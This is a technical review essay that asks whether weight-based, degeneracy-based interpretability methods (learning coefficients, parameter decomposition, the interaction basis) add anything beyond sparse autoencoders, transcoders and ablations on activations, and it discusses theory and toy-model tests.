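# Do degeneracy-based methods add anything beyond sparse dictionary learning on activations?

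## Sparse dictionaries, ablations and degeneracy: the methods being compared

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. An explanation can start from the network's parameters or from its activations. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers set during training. A language model has millions to many billions of them, and they stay the same whatever text it reads. The activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they change with every word. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies a vector of activations x by a matrix of weights W and outputs Wx. One can ask what x represents or what W does.

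Most of the field has studied activations. Its main tools are sparse dictionaries, which express activations as sums of a few recognisable pieces, and ablations, in which researchers remove part of the network and see what breaks. A smaller group has studied the weights, especially degeneracy, which means that many changes to the weights leave the network's behaviour unchanged. Researchers still dispute whether the work on weights has found anything that the work on activations had not found or could not find.

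Nearly all the networks discussed here are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each, called the residual stream. Each layer computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Attention heads carry information from one token's vector to another's. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small networks with a nonlinear step in the middle, process each token's vector separately.

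### Dictionaries trained on activations

A typical neuron responds to many unrelated things, which makes individual neurons hard to interpret. The usual explanation is superposition. According to *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a methods paper from the AI company Anthropic, a network must represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept across many of them. On this account, the meaningful units are directions in activation space, which researchers have to find.

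A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this, trained on activations collected from a model whose own weights stay frozen. Its encoder computes f = ReLU(Ex + b), where the matrix E has many more rows than x has entries and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild the input as x̂ = Df + d. Each column of D is a direction, which researchers call a feature or a latent, and the matching entry of f gives the strength of that feature on the current input. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the training loss is

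‖x − x̂‖² + α‖f‖₁.

The first term penalises bad reconstruction. The second penalises the sum of the feature strengths, weighted by α, which drives most of them to zero. Without the second term, a dictionary wider than x could reconstruct x perfectly in infinitely many uninformative ways. *Position* (2025), a primer and argument about the uses of SAEs, describes an alternative called TopK, which drops the second term and keeps only the K largest entries of f.

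*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), the archived version of a 2024 study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, calls the result an "approximate decomposition" of the activations. Only a very small fraction of the features is active for any one token. The approximation matters because the network may use the remainder x − x̂, which the dictionary leaves out.

The researcher chooses the dictionary's width, and the features depend on that choice. A larger dictionary tends to replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, which is called feature splitting. For example, a feature for surnames might be replaced by one for Polish surnames and another for English ones. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, attribute feature splitting to the training loss, because an SAE can always become sparser with more features, even if the network doesn't use the finer distinction.

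An SAE describes the features present at one point in a network, but not how the next layer transforms them. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) develops transcoders for that purpose. A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but instead of reconstructing its own input, it takes an MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output. Its loss is ‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² plus a sparsity penalty. Researchers can then replace the MLP with the trained transcoder. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses transcoders with 163,840 features per layer and describes training runs of up to billions of tokens.

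Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which fixes what it reads, and a decoder vector, which fixes what it writes. For two features at the same token, the direct influence of the earlier one on the later one is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (its decoder vector · the later feature's encoder vector).

Only the activation depends on the input. The dot product is a fixed connection strength, so researchers can make some statements that hold for all inputs. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, Dunefsky and colleagues took one feature from the first MLP and ranked the whole vocabulary by how strongly each token would activate it, without running the model on any text. Fragments such as "kowski" and "owsky" ranked highest. They also read 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features from Pythia-410M, one of a family of open research models, without knowing which were which. They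 judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. The sample is small, but it provides no evidence that the change of target makes features harder to interpret.

So the distinction between studying activations and studying weights is less sharp than the names suggest. A transcoder learns from the model's activations and produces a set of weights, though these are its own weights rather than the model's.

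In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so a feature that persists across layers need not appear separately in each one. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer model. They tested the largest on prompts where the original model predicted the correct next token with less than 80% confidence. When the CLT replaced all of the model's MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of these prompts. To study a single prompt, they add the reconstruction errors back in, which makes the outputs match exactly.

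A replacement model can match the original model's outputs without computing them the same way, so Ameisen and colleagues perturb features and check whether the original responds as the replacement predicts. They call the degree of agreement mechanistic faithfulness. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a Boolean toy network with a known mechanism, CLTs could represent a computation of several steps as a sum of one-step computations, and that the usual sparsity penalties could favor this.

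### Ablation

Ablation needs no dictionary. A researcher picks a component (a head, an MLP, a feature), replaces its output with zero or with its average over many inputs, and measures how much the prediction changes. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. If removing a head changes the next-token probabilities a lot, the network relied on that head.

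The result of an ablation depends on what the researcher removes and what replaces it. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives a two-parameter example of why the choice of what to remove matters. The output is a + b − ab, and a and b both equal 1, so the output is 1. It stays at 1 if either parameter is set to zero, but falls to 0 if both are. Anyone who removed one parameter at a time would conclude that neither does anything. Trained transformers contain such cases, where backup heads share a role. Replacing a component with its mean can also mislead. If the component writes the same value on every test input, the replacement changes nothing, even if the network would fail without that value.

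### Degeneracy and the learning coefficient

A network is degenerate if its weights can move in some direction with little or no effect on its behaviour. Some degeneracy comes from the architecture. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of an attention head, where two weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other changes nothing. Other degeneracy depends on what the network has learned. Singular learning theory (SLT), which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models with degenerate parameters, provides a way to measure how degenerate a network is.

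Suppose a model has two parameters, u and v, measured from their trained values, and its loss (its error minus the error at the trained values) is (u + v)². Starting from the trained values, raising u by 0.1 and lowering v by 0.1 keeps the loss at zero, because the data constrain only the sum of the parameters. We can quantify this by measuring how fast the area of nearby settings with loss below a small tolerance ε shrinks as ε does.

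| Loss | Region with loss below ε | Area in proportion to | LLC | Fall in area when ε falls 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u² + v² | Disc of radius ε^(1/2) | ε | 1 | 10,000-fold |
| u² + v⁴ | Oval, about ε^(1/2) by ε^(1/4) | ε^(3/4) | 3/4 | 1,000-fold |
| (u + v)² | Strip of fixed length, width about ε^(1/2) | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 | 100-fold |

The exponent is the local learning coefficient, or LLC. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it for any number of parameters. As ε goes to zero, the volume V(ε) of the low-loss region around a trained solution behaves like

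V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the LLC and m is a whole number, equal to 1 in all three examples. A lower λ means more room to move, hence more degeneracy. One can also read λ as the number of extra bits of precision it takes to halve an already small error. In the simple cases it counts directions. One along which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2, one along which it rises as a fourth power adds 1/4, and an unused one adds nothing. If the data pin down all d parameters in the ordinary quadratic way, λ is d/2. The counting breaks down when directions interact. For the product u²v⁴, where the loss is zero along both axes, λ is only 1/4.

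The LLC differs from the basin's steepness. Multiplying u² + v² by 100 makes the basin much steeper, but the area still shrinks in proportion to ε, so the LLC is still 1. The standard measure of steepness is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how fast the model's predictions change as the parameters move in each direction. Ji and colleagues prove that if the number of independent parameter directions that affect the predictions is the same everywhere near the trained solution, the LLC is half that number, or half the rank of the Fisher matrix. In such cases SLT adds no information beyond the matrix. The LLC and half the rank differ in the middle row of the table, if we treat its loss as the KL divergence from the trained model's predictions. The matrix is nonzero only in the u direction, so half its rank is 1/2, but the LLC is 3/4.

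A definition that takes ε to zero is awkward for real networks, which stop training with some noise left in them. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate this with one parameter w and the loss c²w² + w⁴, where c is tiny. At moderate tolerances, the quartic term dominates and the exponent is 1/4. The quadratic term raises the exponent to 1/2 only at very small tolerances. The terms are equal at w = c, where the loss is of order c⁴ (the paper prints the crossover as c^(1/4), which looks like an error). They propose choosing a tolerance and measuring the exponent there. They also propose measuring loss as distance from the trained network's own outputs, since two networks can have the same average error and compute different functions. They call twice the resulting coefficient the effective parameter count.

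Nobody can compute a volume in a billion dimensions directly, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. The recipe of Lau and colleagues starts from the trained parameters w₀ and draws other settings w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²).

Here L is the loss, n is the number of data points, and β is an inverse temperature, set to 1/log n: the lower it is, the more freely the draws wander into high-loss territory. The γ term is a leash that keeps them near w₀. The estimate is the average rise in loss over the draws, scaled up:

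λ̂ = nβ × (average of L(w) − L(w₀)).

A short calculation shows why this counts directions. For the loss u² + v⁴ without the leash, nβu² averages exactly 1/2 over the draws and nβv⁴ averages exactly 1/4, so the estimate is 3/4, the correct value. The leash makes the estimate a little less accurate, because a direction contributes less than it should when its pull from the data is weak compared with γ. An estimate made with real settings therefore depends on the steepness of the loss as well as the exponent, which is meant to be independent of steepness.

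The usual way to make the draws is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps on small batches of data and adds random noise to each. Lau and colleagues checked their estimator on deep linear networks of up to 100 million parameters, where the true value is known from theory. No such check exists for large transformers. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated LLCs for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and they say that the true values are unknown. As indirect support, they found that models with higher estimates tend to be harder to compress. This is evidence that the estimates track a real property of the weights, but it doesn't show that they equal λ.

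### Two ways of using degeneracy

So far, a direction has counted as free only if moving along it doesn't raise the average loss over the whole dataset. One family of methods works with this geometry of the loss. It includes the LLC, versions of the LLC restricted to one component or one kind of data, and susceptibilities, which measure how a component responds when one kind of data gets slightly more weight. These methods return numbers that can show, for example, that the data constrain a head more tightly than before, but researchers still have to work out what the head computes.

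Parameter decomposition, the other family, tries to supply the parts themselves, and relies on degeneracy that holds only for some inputs. For example, a model might output ax₁ + bx₂ on data where exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is zero in each input. Over the full dataset both weights matter, so the LLC is 1 and there is no degeneracy. But on any input with x₂ = 0, b can take any value without changing the output. Braun and colleagues make the same point with a stored fact. A network might store the fact that the sky is blue along a single direction in parameter space, perhaps spread over several layers. A change along that direction alters the output on text about the colour of the sky, but deleting it should make no difference on other text.

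Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) writes the network's whole parameter vector as a sum of components. It trains the components so that they add up to the original weights, only a few are needed to reproduce the network's output on any given input, and each is simple, which in practice means low-rank matrices in few layers. For each batch of inputs, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed, keeps only the top few, and trains them to match the original output. APD learns how to group inputs during training, whereas a researcher who restricts an LLC to part of the data has to choose that part beforehand.

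The successors to APD, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), use smaller pieces. They split each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, each of which reads from one direction and writes to one direction. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) explains that a learned function gives every subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 at each token position, where 0 means the subcomponent can be removed there without harm. SPD tests these values with random partial removals. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) introduced VPD, which adds an adversarial search for the most damaging removals and a loss term that encourages simplicity. The earlier papers dealt mostly with toy models.

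Parameter decomposition is therefore a kind of ablation in which the units are learned. A conventional ablation study takes heads and MLPs as given, or uses units from an SAE.

### What would count as adding something

The claim that degeneracy-based methods add something to dictionaries and ablations can mean three things, each requiring different evidence. The easiest to support is that a degeneracy-based method produced a new finding, which requires only that the finding is true and absent from the earlier literature. But the finding may be new only because nobody had applied an SAE to the same model and question, so the claim is more informative when somebody has compared the two methods.

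A method might instead reach a known finding with less effort or more reliably. Showing this requires comparing the methods on the same network, counting the compute used to train the dictionary or run the sampler, and measuring how often each method gets the answer wrong. A weight-based measurement that runs automatically over every component and checkpoint could be worth having even if a researcher using ablations would eventually have reached the same findings.

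The strongest claim is that dictionaries and ablations could not have produced the finding. It is also the hardest to show, because every perturbation of a component's weights has an exact counterpart among interventions on activations, which Ji and colleagues express in an equation. If we change one head's parameters, record how its output changes at every token, then restore the parameters and add the recorded changes to its output, the predictions are identical to those of the modified network. Any effect on the network's behaviour found by perturbing the weights would therefore also appear under the matching intervention on activations.

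The equivalence holds only if the patch covers the component's whole output wherever it occurs and matches the change that the weights would have produced. Zeroing a head, or replacing its output with an average, may not meet these conditions. So the ablations people usually run can miss a result that a different ablation would find. The difference between the two may be small, as in the a + b − ab example, where single removals miss the structure but a joint removal exposes it.

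Dictionaries raise a similar difficulty. When an SAE fails to find a mechanism, the result applies only to that SAE, with its width and penalty, and a critic can always ask for a larger one or a different loss. Unless someone proves a theorem about all dictionaries of a given type, "could not" has to mean "could not with a stated set of tools". The most promising basis for such a proof is the requirement that the patches come from the weights. A single change to the weights determines how a component's output changes on every input at once, and researchers can't work out from activations alone which combinations of changes the weights could produce.

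## Theoretical reasons to look at parameters rather than activations

According to *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, a post from Goodfire, the company that developed SPD and VPD, researchers understand a network's activations better than the parameters that process them. The theoretical case for studying parameters has three premises: activations reflect the data as well as the computation, a dictionary that imitates a layer can compute things the layer can't, and the parameters do the computing. All three are at least partly true, but it is less clear that together they imply that studying parameters would reveal something that experiments on activations would miss.

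### What activations contain

Text has structure, so the activations of a network reading text will have structure too, even if the network does nothing useful with it. Ji and colleagues gave strings of nested brackets to Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters. They then fitted a linear probe, a formula that predicts some quantity from the activations, to the number of open brackets. The probe explained 86% of the variation before training had started. The untrained network had random weights and can't have learned to count brackets, but its activations kept enough information about the input for a probe to recover the count. By contrast, a probe for the distance back to the last unmatched bracket explained 3% of the variation before training and 68% afterwards.

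A standard SAE has the same weakness, because it is trained to reconstruct activations whether or not later layers use them. If activations vary a lot along a direction that doesn't affect the rest of the network, the SAE still needs features for that direction.

A dictionary can also miss real structure. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) shows that each SAE design has a built-in assumption about how a network arranges concepts. A ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space, so it can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. TopK features compete with each other, which allows more flexible boundaries, but every input activates the same number of features. That suits concepts that all occupy the same number of dimensions, but real concepts seem to vary. Earlier work found that language models represent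 the days of the week as a circle in two dimensions, while other concepts need only one. In the experiments in *Projecting Assumptions*, SAEs systematically missed concepts that violated their assumptions.

These problems don't by themselves justify looking at parameters. If a dictionary lists features that the network doesn't use, researchers can ablate each feature and discard those whose ablation makes no difference. If it misses concepts, they can change the dictionary, as Hindupur and colleagues did with a new SAE that found concepts the others had missed. Parameter decomposition also makes assumptions, such as that the pieces are rank-one and sparsely used, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* acknowledges that its simplicity penalty may not be the best choice.

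### What a transcoder can compute

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* objects that transcoders have a different functional form from the network. Dunefsky and colleagues designed the transcoder to be wider than the MLP it approximates, with a different set of nonlinear units. An explanation in terms of those units is hard to relate to the network's own weights. It therefore gives little guidance on which weights to edit, and it may not hold on data unlike the transcoder's training data.

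A small example shows how bad the mismatch can get. Suppose a layer has one neuron and computes ReLU(x), and the training data contain only x = 1 and x = 2. A transcoder with two features could learn this instead:

| Input x | Layer: ReLU(x) | Transcoder: ReLU(3 − 2x) + ReLU(2x − 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| 1 (training) | 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| 2 (training) | 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 + 4 = 4 |

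The transcoder matches the layer exactly on the training data. It uses one active feature per input, with the same strength as the layer's own neuron, so the sparsity penalty is the same for both. But it has separate features for "1" and "2" where the layer has a single mechanism, and it is wrong everywhere else in the table. Its function falls and then rises, which no single ReLU neuron could compute. Adding x = 0 and x = 3 to the training data would expose this particular error. Real transcoders train on far more data and have far more features, so how often they make this kind of error is an empirical question.

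Parameter decomposition partly avoids the problem. Its pieces, plus a correction term for whatever they leave out, add up to the original weights, so the decomposed network is identical to the original when nothing is removed. But when the network runs with only the pieces that the causal importance function selects for each token, it uses different weights at different tokens, which the original never does. In principle, the function could do some of the computation itself by switching pieces on and off.

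VPD guards against this during training. If a piece has importance g at some token, its weight there can be multiplied by any number between g and 1, and the output should stay the same. Leaving every piece fully in place is always allowed, so the method can't depend on a piece being off, to the extent that training meets this requirement.

### Three sources of degeneracy

The remaining premise is that the parameters are the network's mechanisms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* defines mechanisms as whatever the network uses to get from its input to its output, and assumes that a network doesn't use all of them on every input. Parameters fit this description, because weights contribute nothing on a given input if they read from a direction in which the activations have no component, or if they feed a ReLU neuron that stays off.

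The difficulty is that the raw weights are one long list of numbers with no marked divisions, and many of them do nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this degeneracy is a central obstacle to reverse engineering, because it hides structure in the weights and the activations alike. Their 2024 paper traces it to three causes, starting from the rate at which the output changes with a single weight. For a weight that carries activation fⱼ into neuron i of the next layer, this rate is

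fⱼ × (rate at which the output changes with the input to neuron i).

If either factor is redundant across the dataset, some combination of weights is free to move.

**Linearly dependent activations.** Suppose two neurons always have equal activations. For any neuron in the next layer, we can increase the weight from one by 0.1 and decrease the weight from the other by 0.1 without changing the network's output. If the next layer has 1,000 neurons, we can do this separately for each, so a single dependency creates 1,000 directions in weight space that leave the output unchanged.

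**Linearly dependent gradients.** Suppose the output depends on the inputs to two neurons, p₁ and p₂, only through their sum. Changing p₁ then has no effect on the output if p₂ changes by the opposite amount. In general, though, gradients describe only the effect of small changes. If the output is p² and p is zero on all the data, the gradient is zero, but moving p away from zero still raises the squared error in proportion to p⁴, so this direction is only partly free.

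ReLU neurons that fire on the same inputs add free directions in parameter space, along which the weights can change without changing the network's output. If two such neurons have outputs h₁ and h₂, and the next layer receives ah₁ + bh₂, we can rewire the first neuron to compute h₁ + h₂ and change the second coefficient to b − a. This leaves the sum unchanged, because a(h₁ + h₂) + (b − a)h₂ = ah₁ + bh₂. A block of s synchronised neurons has s² free directions, before correcting for overlap with other causes of degeneracy. Ten neurons with ten different firing patterns have 10 free directions, which come from rescaling each neuron. Two blocks of five have 50, and a single block of ten has 100. Attention heads with identical attention patterns have a similar freedom.

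Bushnaq and colleagues derive these results for fully connected networks and don't claim that the list is complete. All three causes also depend on the dataset. Two neurons that agree on every training input may disagree on a new one, so the complaint that activations reflect the data applies to degeneracy as well. They reply that training usually includes weight decay, which favors small weights and so should push weights that read from unused directions towards zero. The trained network would then tend to ignore those directions on new inputs too, though this isn't guaranteed.

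### Removing degeneracy by a change of basis

If many weight settings are equivalent, a good description of the network should be the same for all of them. Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that such a description would also be easier to interpret. As partial support, they show that they can choose variables in a fully connected ReLU network so that each free direction due to dependent activations or synchronised neurons removes at least one interaction between adjacent layers.

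That construction is awkward when the dependencies are only approximate, so they propose a more practical one called the interaction basis. For each layer, it works as follows:

1. Rotate the activations so that they are uncorrelated, drop the directions they never enter, and rescale the rest to the same average size.
2. Rotate again to separate the directions by how strongly they affect the output, drop those with no effect, and rescale the rest by the size of their effect.

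Multiplying a layer's activations by any invertible matrix, and undoing this in the next layer's weights, does not change the basis except for signs, provided no two directions have equal effect. In a purely linear network, each basis variable interacts with only one variable in the next layer. The basis handles dependence among activations and among gradients, but not synchronised ReLUs. It also assumes that activations and gradients are statistically independent of each other, and it cannot represent superposition because it never has more directions than the layer has dimensions. A variant worked on toy models but was much less useful on language models.

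The interaction basis is a basis for activations, computed from activations and gradients. The second step discards directions that don't affect the output, which also addresses the first complaint against SAEs. So this part of the theory of degeneracy is an argument for a better way to look at activations.

### Degeneracy and modularity

The same paper argues, more ambitiously, that degeneracy should favour networks made of separate modules. The argument depends on whether free directions interfere with one another. If the loss is u²v² and we start at u = v = 0, we can move u or v alone without raising the loss, but moving both raises it. Free directions in two unconnected modules can't interfere with each other, so they add up. If the first module passes a variable to the second, only movements that leave this variable unchanged are guaranteed not to raise the loss. More connections therefore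 mean fewer guaranteed free directions and, other things equal, a higher LLC. Since SLT predicts a bias towards solutions with low LLCs, it should also predict some bias towards modularity.

Bushnaq and colleagues turn this into a rule for scoring connections. If ε is the loss we are willing to ignore, an independent connection of strength w counts as

1 − 2 log w / log ε,

with a minimum of zero. For ε = 0.0001, a connection of strength 1 counts fully, one of strength 0.1 counts half, and one of strength 0.01 doesn't count. Researchers could then look for modules by dividing the network so that the total score of the connections between parts is as low as possible.

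The argument has large gaps, most of which the authors point out. It holds the weights between modules fixed, and letting them vary might add degrees of freedom that change the comparison. There may also be many more non-modular solutions than modular ones, or no modular solution with a low loss. Finally, SLT's result about a bias towards low LLCs applies to Bayesian learning, whereas neural networks learn by gradient descent.

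### The loss geometry of a program

Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, make a related claim about programs, where the mathematics can be exact. They consider Turing machines, idealised computers that follow a table of rules. A universal machine reads such a table from a tape and follows its rules. They replace each entry on the tape with a probability distribution, so the universal machine sometimes misreads an entry. Programs are then points in a continuous space, and each has a loss that depends on how often misreadings make its answers wrong.

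Let gᵢ(x) be the number of ways in which a single misreading of entry i can flip the program's answer on input x. Murfet and Troiani use a polynomial H with the same geometry as the loss, and show that at the program

½ ∂²H/∂wᵢ∂wⱼ = average over inputs of gᵢ(x)gⱼ(x).

If a program handles some inputs with one set of rules and the rest with another, entries from different sets never matter on the same input, so the product is always zero and the matrix of second derivatives splits into two blocks. If a program can recover from any single misreading, every gᵢ is zero and so is the whole matrix. Two programs can therefore give the same answers but have different loss geometries, and Bayesian learning can assign higher probability to one of them because of how the programs work internally.

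This is good evidence that a program's internal structure affects the loss, but weaker evidence that we can infer the structure from the loss, because quite different programs might affect it in the same way. There is no general definition of a program's internal structure to check against, so Murfet and Troiani rely on worked examples, which concern Turing machines rather than trained networks. The functions gᵢ also record the results of interventions, namely whether damaging one entry changes the answer.

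### Weight changes as activation patches

The most direct challenge to the parameter case is the equivalence, described earlier, between changing a component's weights and patching the resulting change into its output. Ji and colleagues prove it by following the computation forwards. Neither intervention affects anything before the component, and both give the component the same output. Each later component then has the same weights and inputs in both cases, so the prediction is the same. When they tried this in Pythia-1B, the predictions matched up to rounding error.

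Patches can produce every effect that weight changes can, and some that weight changes can't. Suppose a component computes wx and receives the inputs 1 and 2. Raising w by 0.1 raises the outputs by 0.1 and 0.2. A patch can raise the first output without changing the second, but no value of w can do this.

However, the equivalence doesn't show that dictionaries are enough, because it allows any patch, while a dictionary allows only patches along its own features. Part of the change produced by the weights might lie in what the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

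The constant-rank result of Ji and colleagues, which makes the LLC half the rank of the Fisher matrix, narrows the gap further. The argument uses the log-odds of the possible next tokens at every test position. Close to the trained weights, the loss lies between two fixed multiples of the sum of the squared changes in these log-odds. Suppose small weight changes can move the log-odds in r independent directions, and r is the same everywhere nearby. We can then choose coordinates in which the loss behaves like s₁² + … + sᵣ² and does not depend on the other coordinates. Each square contributes 1/2 to the LLC, so the LLC is r/2. A researcher could also find r with small patches that match small weight changes.

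The condition can fail for a single component even when it holds for the whole network. With the loss (y + x²)², the rank r is 1 everywhere and the LLC is 1/2. But if we freeze y at zero and study x alone, the loss becomes x⁴, the LLC is 1/4, and r is 0 at the trained point. Researchers who estimate the LLC of one attention head freeze all the other parameters in the same way.

Even where the result applies, the LLC doesn't measure importance. If a model predicts a normal distribution with mean sθ and variance 1, and θ has been trained to 1, the LLC is 1/2 for every positive s. Setting θ to zero increases the KL divergence by s²/2, which is 0.00005 for s = 0.01 and 5,000 for s = 100.

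Some facts about the parameters can't be learned from experiments on activations, even in principle. Suppose one component computes wx, another computes w³x, and w is zero in both. Their outputs are always zero, and every patch to those outputs has the same effect in both networks. Yet as w moves away from zero, the loss rises as w² in the first and w⁶ in the second, so the LLCs are 1/2 and 1/6. This difference is irrelevant to explaining a prediction, but it affects which solution learning will favour and how coarsely we can round the weights. Parameters also matter for weight edits, since an arbitrary patch to the activations may not correspond to any permanent change to the weights.

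### Practical advantages of perturbing weights

The remaining arguments for parameters are about convenience. One is that a small weight perturbation starts from the trained network, so it doesn't need a replacement value, which can affect the result of an ablation. But the researcher has to decide how far to move the weights and in what units, and in Pythia-1B changing both altered how well the geometry agreed with ablations. One of the measures that Ji and colleagues favour multiplies a component's output by 1 + g, for small g, instead of perturbing weights, and tests how sharply the predictions respond. For negative g, this is a small step towards replacing the output with zero, so the measure still partly relies on a replacement value.

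Another argument is that LLC estimates include more than the Fisher information. They also depend on fourth-order terms in the loss and on interactions, meaning how moving one component changes the network's response to moving another. Ji and colleagues prove that two models can have identical predictions and Fisher matrices but differ in these interactions. The Fisher matrix can therefore miss them, but ablation does not have this limit, because the paper defines an interaction by rescaling the outputs of both components. Ji and colleagues expect the fourth-order term of a single component to follow a trend shared across the network, since it depends partly on how confident the predictions are.

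A better argument is that geometric measurements can cover a whole network automatically. Researchers usually assemble circuits by hand, one task at a time, while a geometric measurement can run on every component at every checkpoint. Single ablations can too, and Ji and colleagues ran them on all 144 of Pythia-1B's heads and MLPs. But 144 components form 10,296 pairs and far too many larger groups to ablate. A sampler that moves all the weights at once returns a number that can reflect interactions within any group, without anyone choosing the group beforehand, but that number doesn't identify the components responsible. Parameter decomposition tries to identify them, and researchers can test it on small networks whose mechanisms they already know.

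## Tests on small networks whose mechanisms are known

Nobody knows in detail how a large language model works, so researchers can't check a decomposition of its weights against a known mechanism. They therefore try new methods first on small networks, trained on tasks so simple that they know, or believe they know, the mechanism. Four papers from between May 2024 and June 2025 tested four degeneracy-based methods this way. Lucius Bushnaq is an author of all four papers, so these are mostly developers' tests of their own methods.

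### Directions that later layers ignore

The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) is a practical version of the interaction basis. LIB measures a direction's effect on the next layer instead of on the final output, which costs less and gave similar results. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, start at the last layer and work backwards. In each earlier layer, they make the activations uncorrelated, drop the directions with almost no variance and rescale the rest, as in the interaction basis. They then

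1. compute, for every input, how fast each feature of the next layer changes with each remaining direction, and stack these derivatives into one tall matrix;
2. rotate to the singular vectors of that matrix, which rank the directions by their effect on the next layer;
3. drop directions with almost no effect and multiply each of the others by the size of its effect.

Finally, the researchers estimate how strongly each feature drives each feature of the next layer, and delete the weakest connections until the network performs worse. A network that needs fewer connections should be easier to understand.

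The baseline was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the uncorrelated directions along which activations vary most, regardless of any effect on later layers. Comparing LIB with PCA shows what the three steps add, but not whether LIB beats a sparse dictionary. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that SAE features seemed easier to interpret than LIB features.

The network with the best-understood mechanism was a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. Earlier work had found that such networks represent numbers as waves of a few frequencies. A simple version scores each possible answer a in proportion to cos(2π(x + y − a)/113), which is highest when a is correct. A good basis should therefore separate the frequencies and contain no directions the network doesn't use.

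LIB clearly helped with the idle directions. Across five copies of the network, trained from different random starting points, Bushnaq and colleagues found about 14 irrelevant features in the middle layer with PCA and 3 with LIB. LIB did not consistently separate the frequencies better. Among the ten most important directions of each layer, the researchers counted those with over 90% of their variance from one frequency. In four of the copies combined, PCA had 63 and LIB had 61. LIB did better only in the fifth, with 13 to PCA's 5. LIB needed fewer connections than PCA across the attention layer in all five copies, but across the MLP in only three.

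The researchers also tested LIB on small CIFAR-10 image classifiers with about 47% accuracy, whose mechanisms were not known beforehand. LIB needed fewer connections than PCA in every layer of every classifier. It also concentrated the distinction between animals and vehicles in one direction per layer, while PCA spread it over several. To test this interpretation, the researchers set the activation along that direction to its average for the image's true category (animal or vehicle). Accuracy on the ten classes rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, as expected if the direction carries that distinction.

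The gain didn't carry over to language models. In GPT-2 small, the first four LIB directions tracked a token's position in the text, but PCA gave very similar results, and most other directions were hard to interpret in either basis. The researchers could delete 80 to 95% of the connections with either method before the loss rose by 0.1. LIB allowed slightly more deletions, but the results were noisy. LIB did better on TinyStories-1M, a far smaller model, but the researchers say that even an improvement of that size would not have made the GPT-2 graph useful.

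They suspect the problem was the interaction basis's assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. The addition network uses only a few frequencies in a 128-dimensional residual stream, so the assumption did no harm there.

### The toy model of superposition, with numbers

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), from January 2025, does not make that assumption. Its training loss has a term for each of three aims, which Braun and colleagues call faithfulness (the components add up to the original weights), minimality (each input needs few components) and simplicity (encouraged by penalising the singular values of each component's matrices).

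Their first test network was the standard toy model of superposition, which squeezes its inputs through a narrower layer and tries to restore them:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

In the smaller version, x has five entries, most of them zero on any given input, and W has two rows and five columns. Training tends to arrange the columns like the corners of a regular pentagon.

Suppose each column has length 1.20 and each bias is −0.45 (idealised numbers, not the trained ones). The dot product of a column with itself is 1.45, with either neighbour 0.45, and with the other two −1.17. If x₁ = 1 and the other inputs are zero, the ReLU receives these values:

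| Entry of x̂ | All five columns | Column 1 only | All except column 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.45 |
| 2 and 5 | 0.00 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| 3 and 4 | −1.62 | −0.45 | −0.45 |
| Output after ReLU | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |

Columns 2 to 5 don't affect the output on this input, so we can shrink any of them towards zero, partly or completely, without changing it. They do matter on other inputs, so this degeneracy holds only for part of the data. The expected answer is therefore five components, each holding one column of W and zeros elsewhere. A singular value decomposition of W couldn't produce them, because a matrix with two rows has at most two singular directions.

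Braun and colleagues matched each column of W to the component closest to it in direction, then averaged the cosines and the ratios of lengths. A perfect decomposition scores 1 on both. With five inputs in two dimensions, APD scored 0.998 for direction and 0.893 for length. With 40 inputs in ten dimensions, it scored 0.996 and 0.935. The directions were almost exact, but the components were too short.

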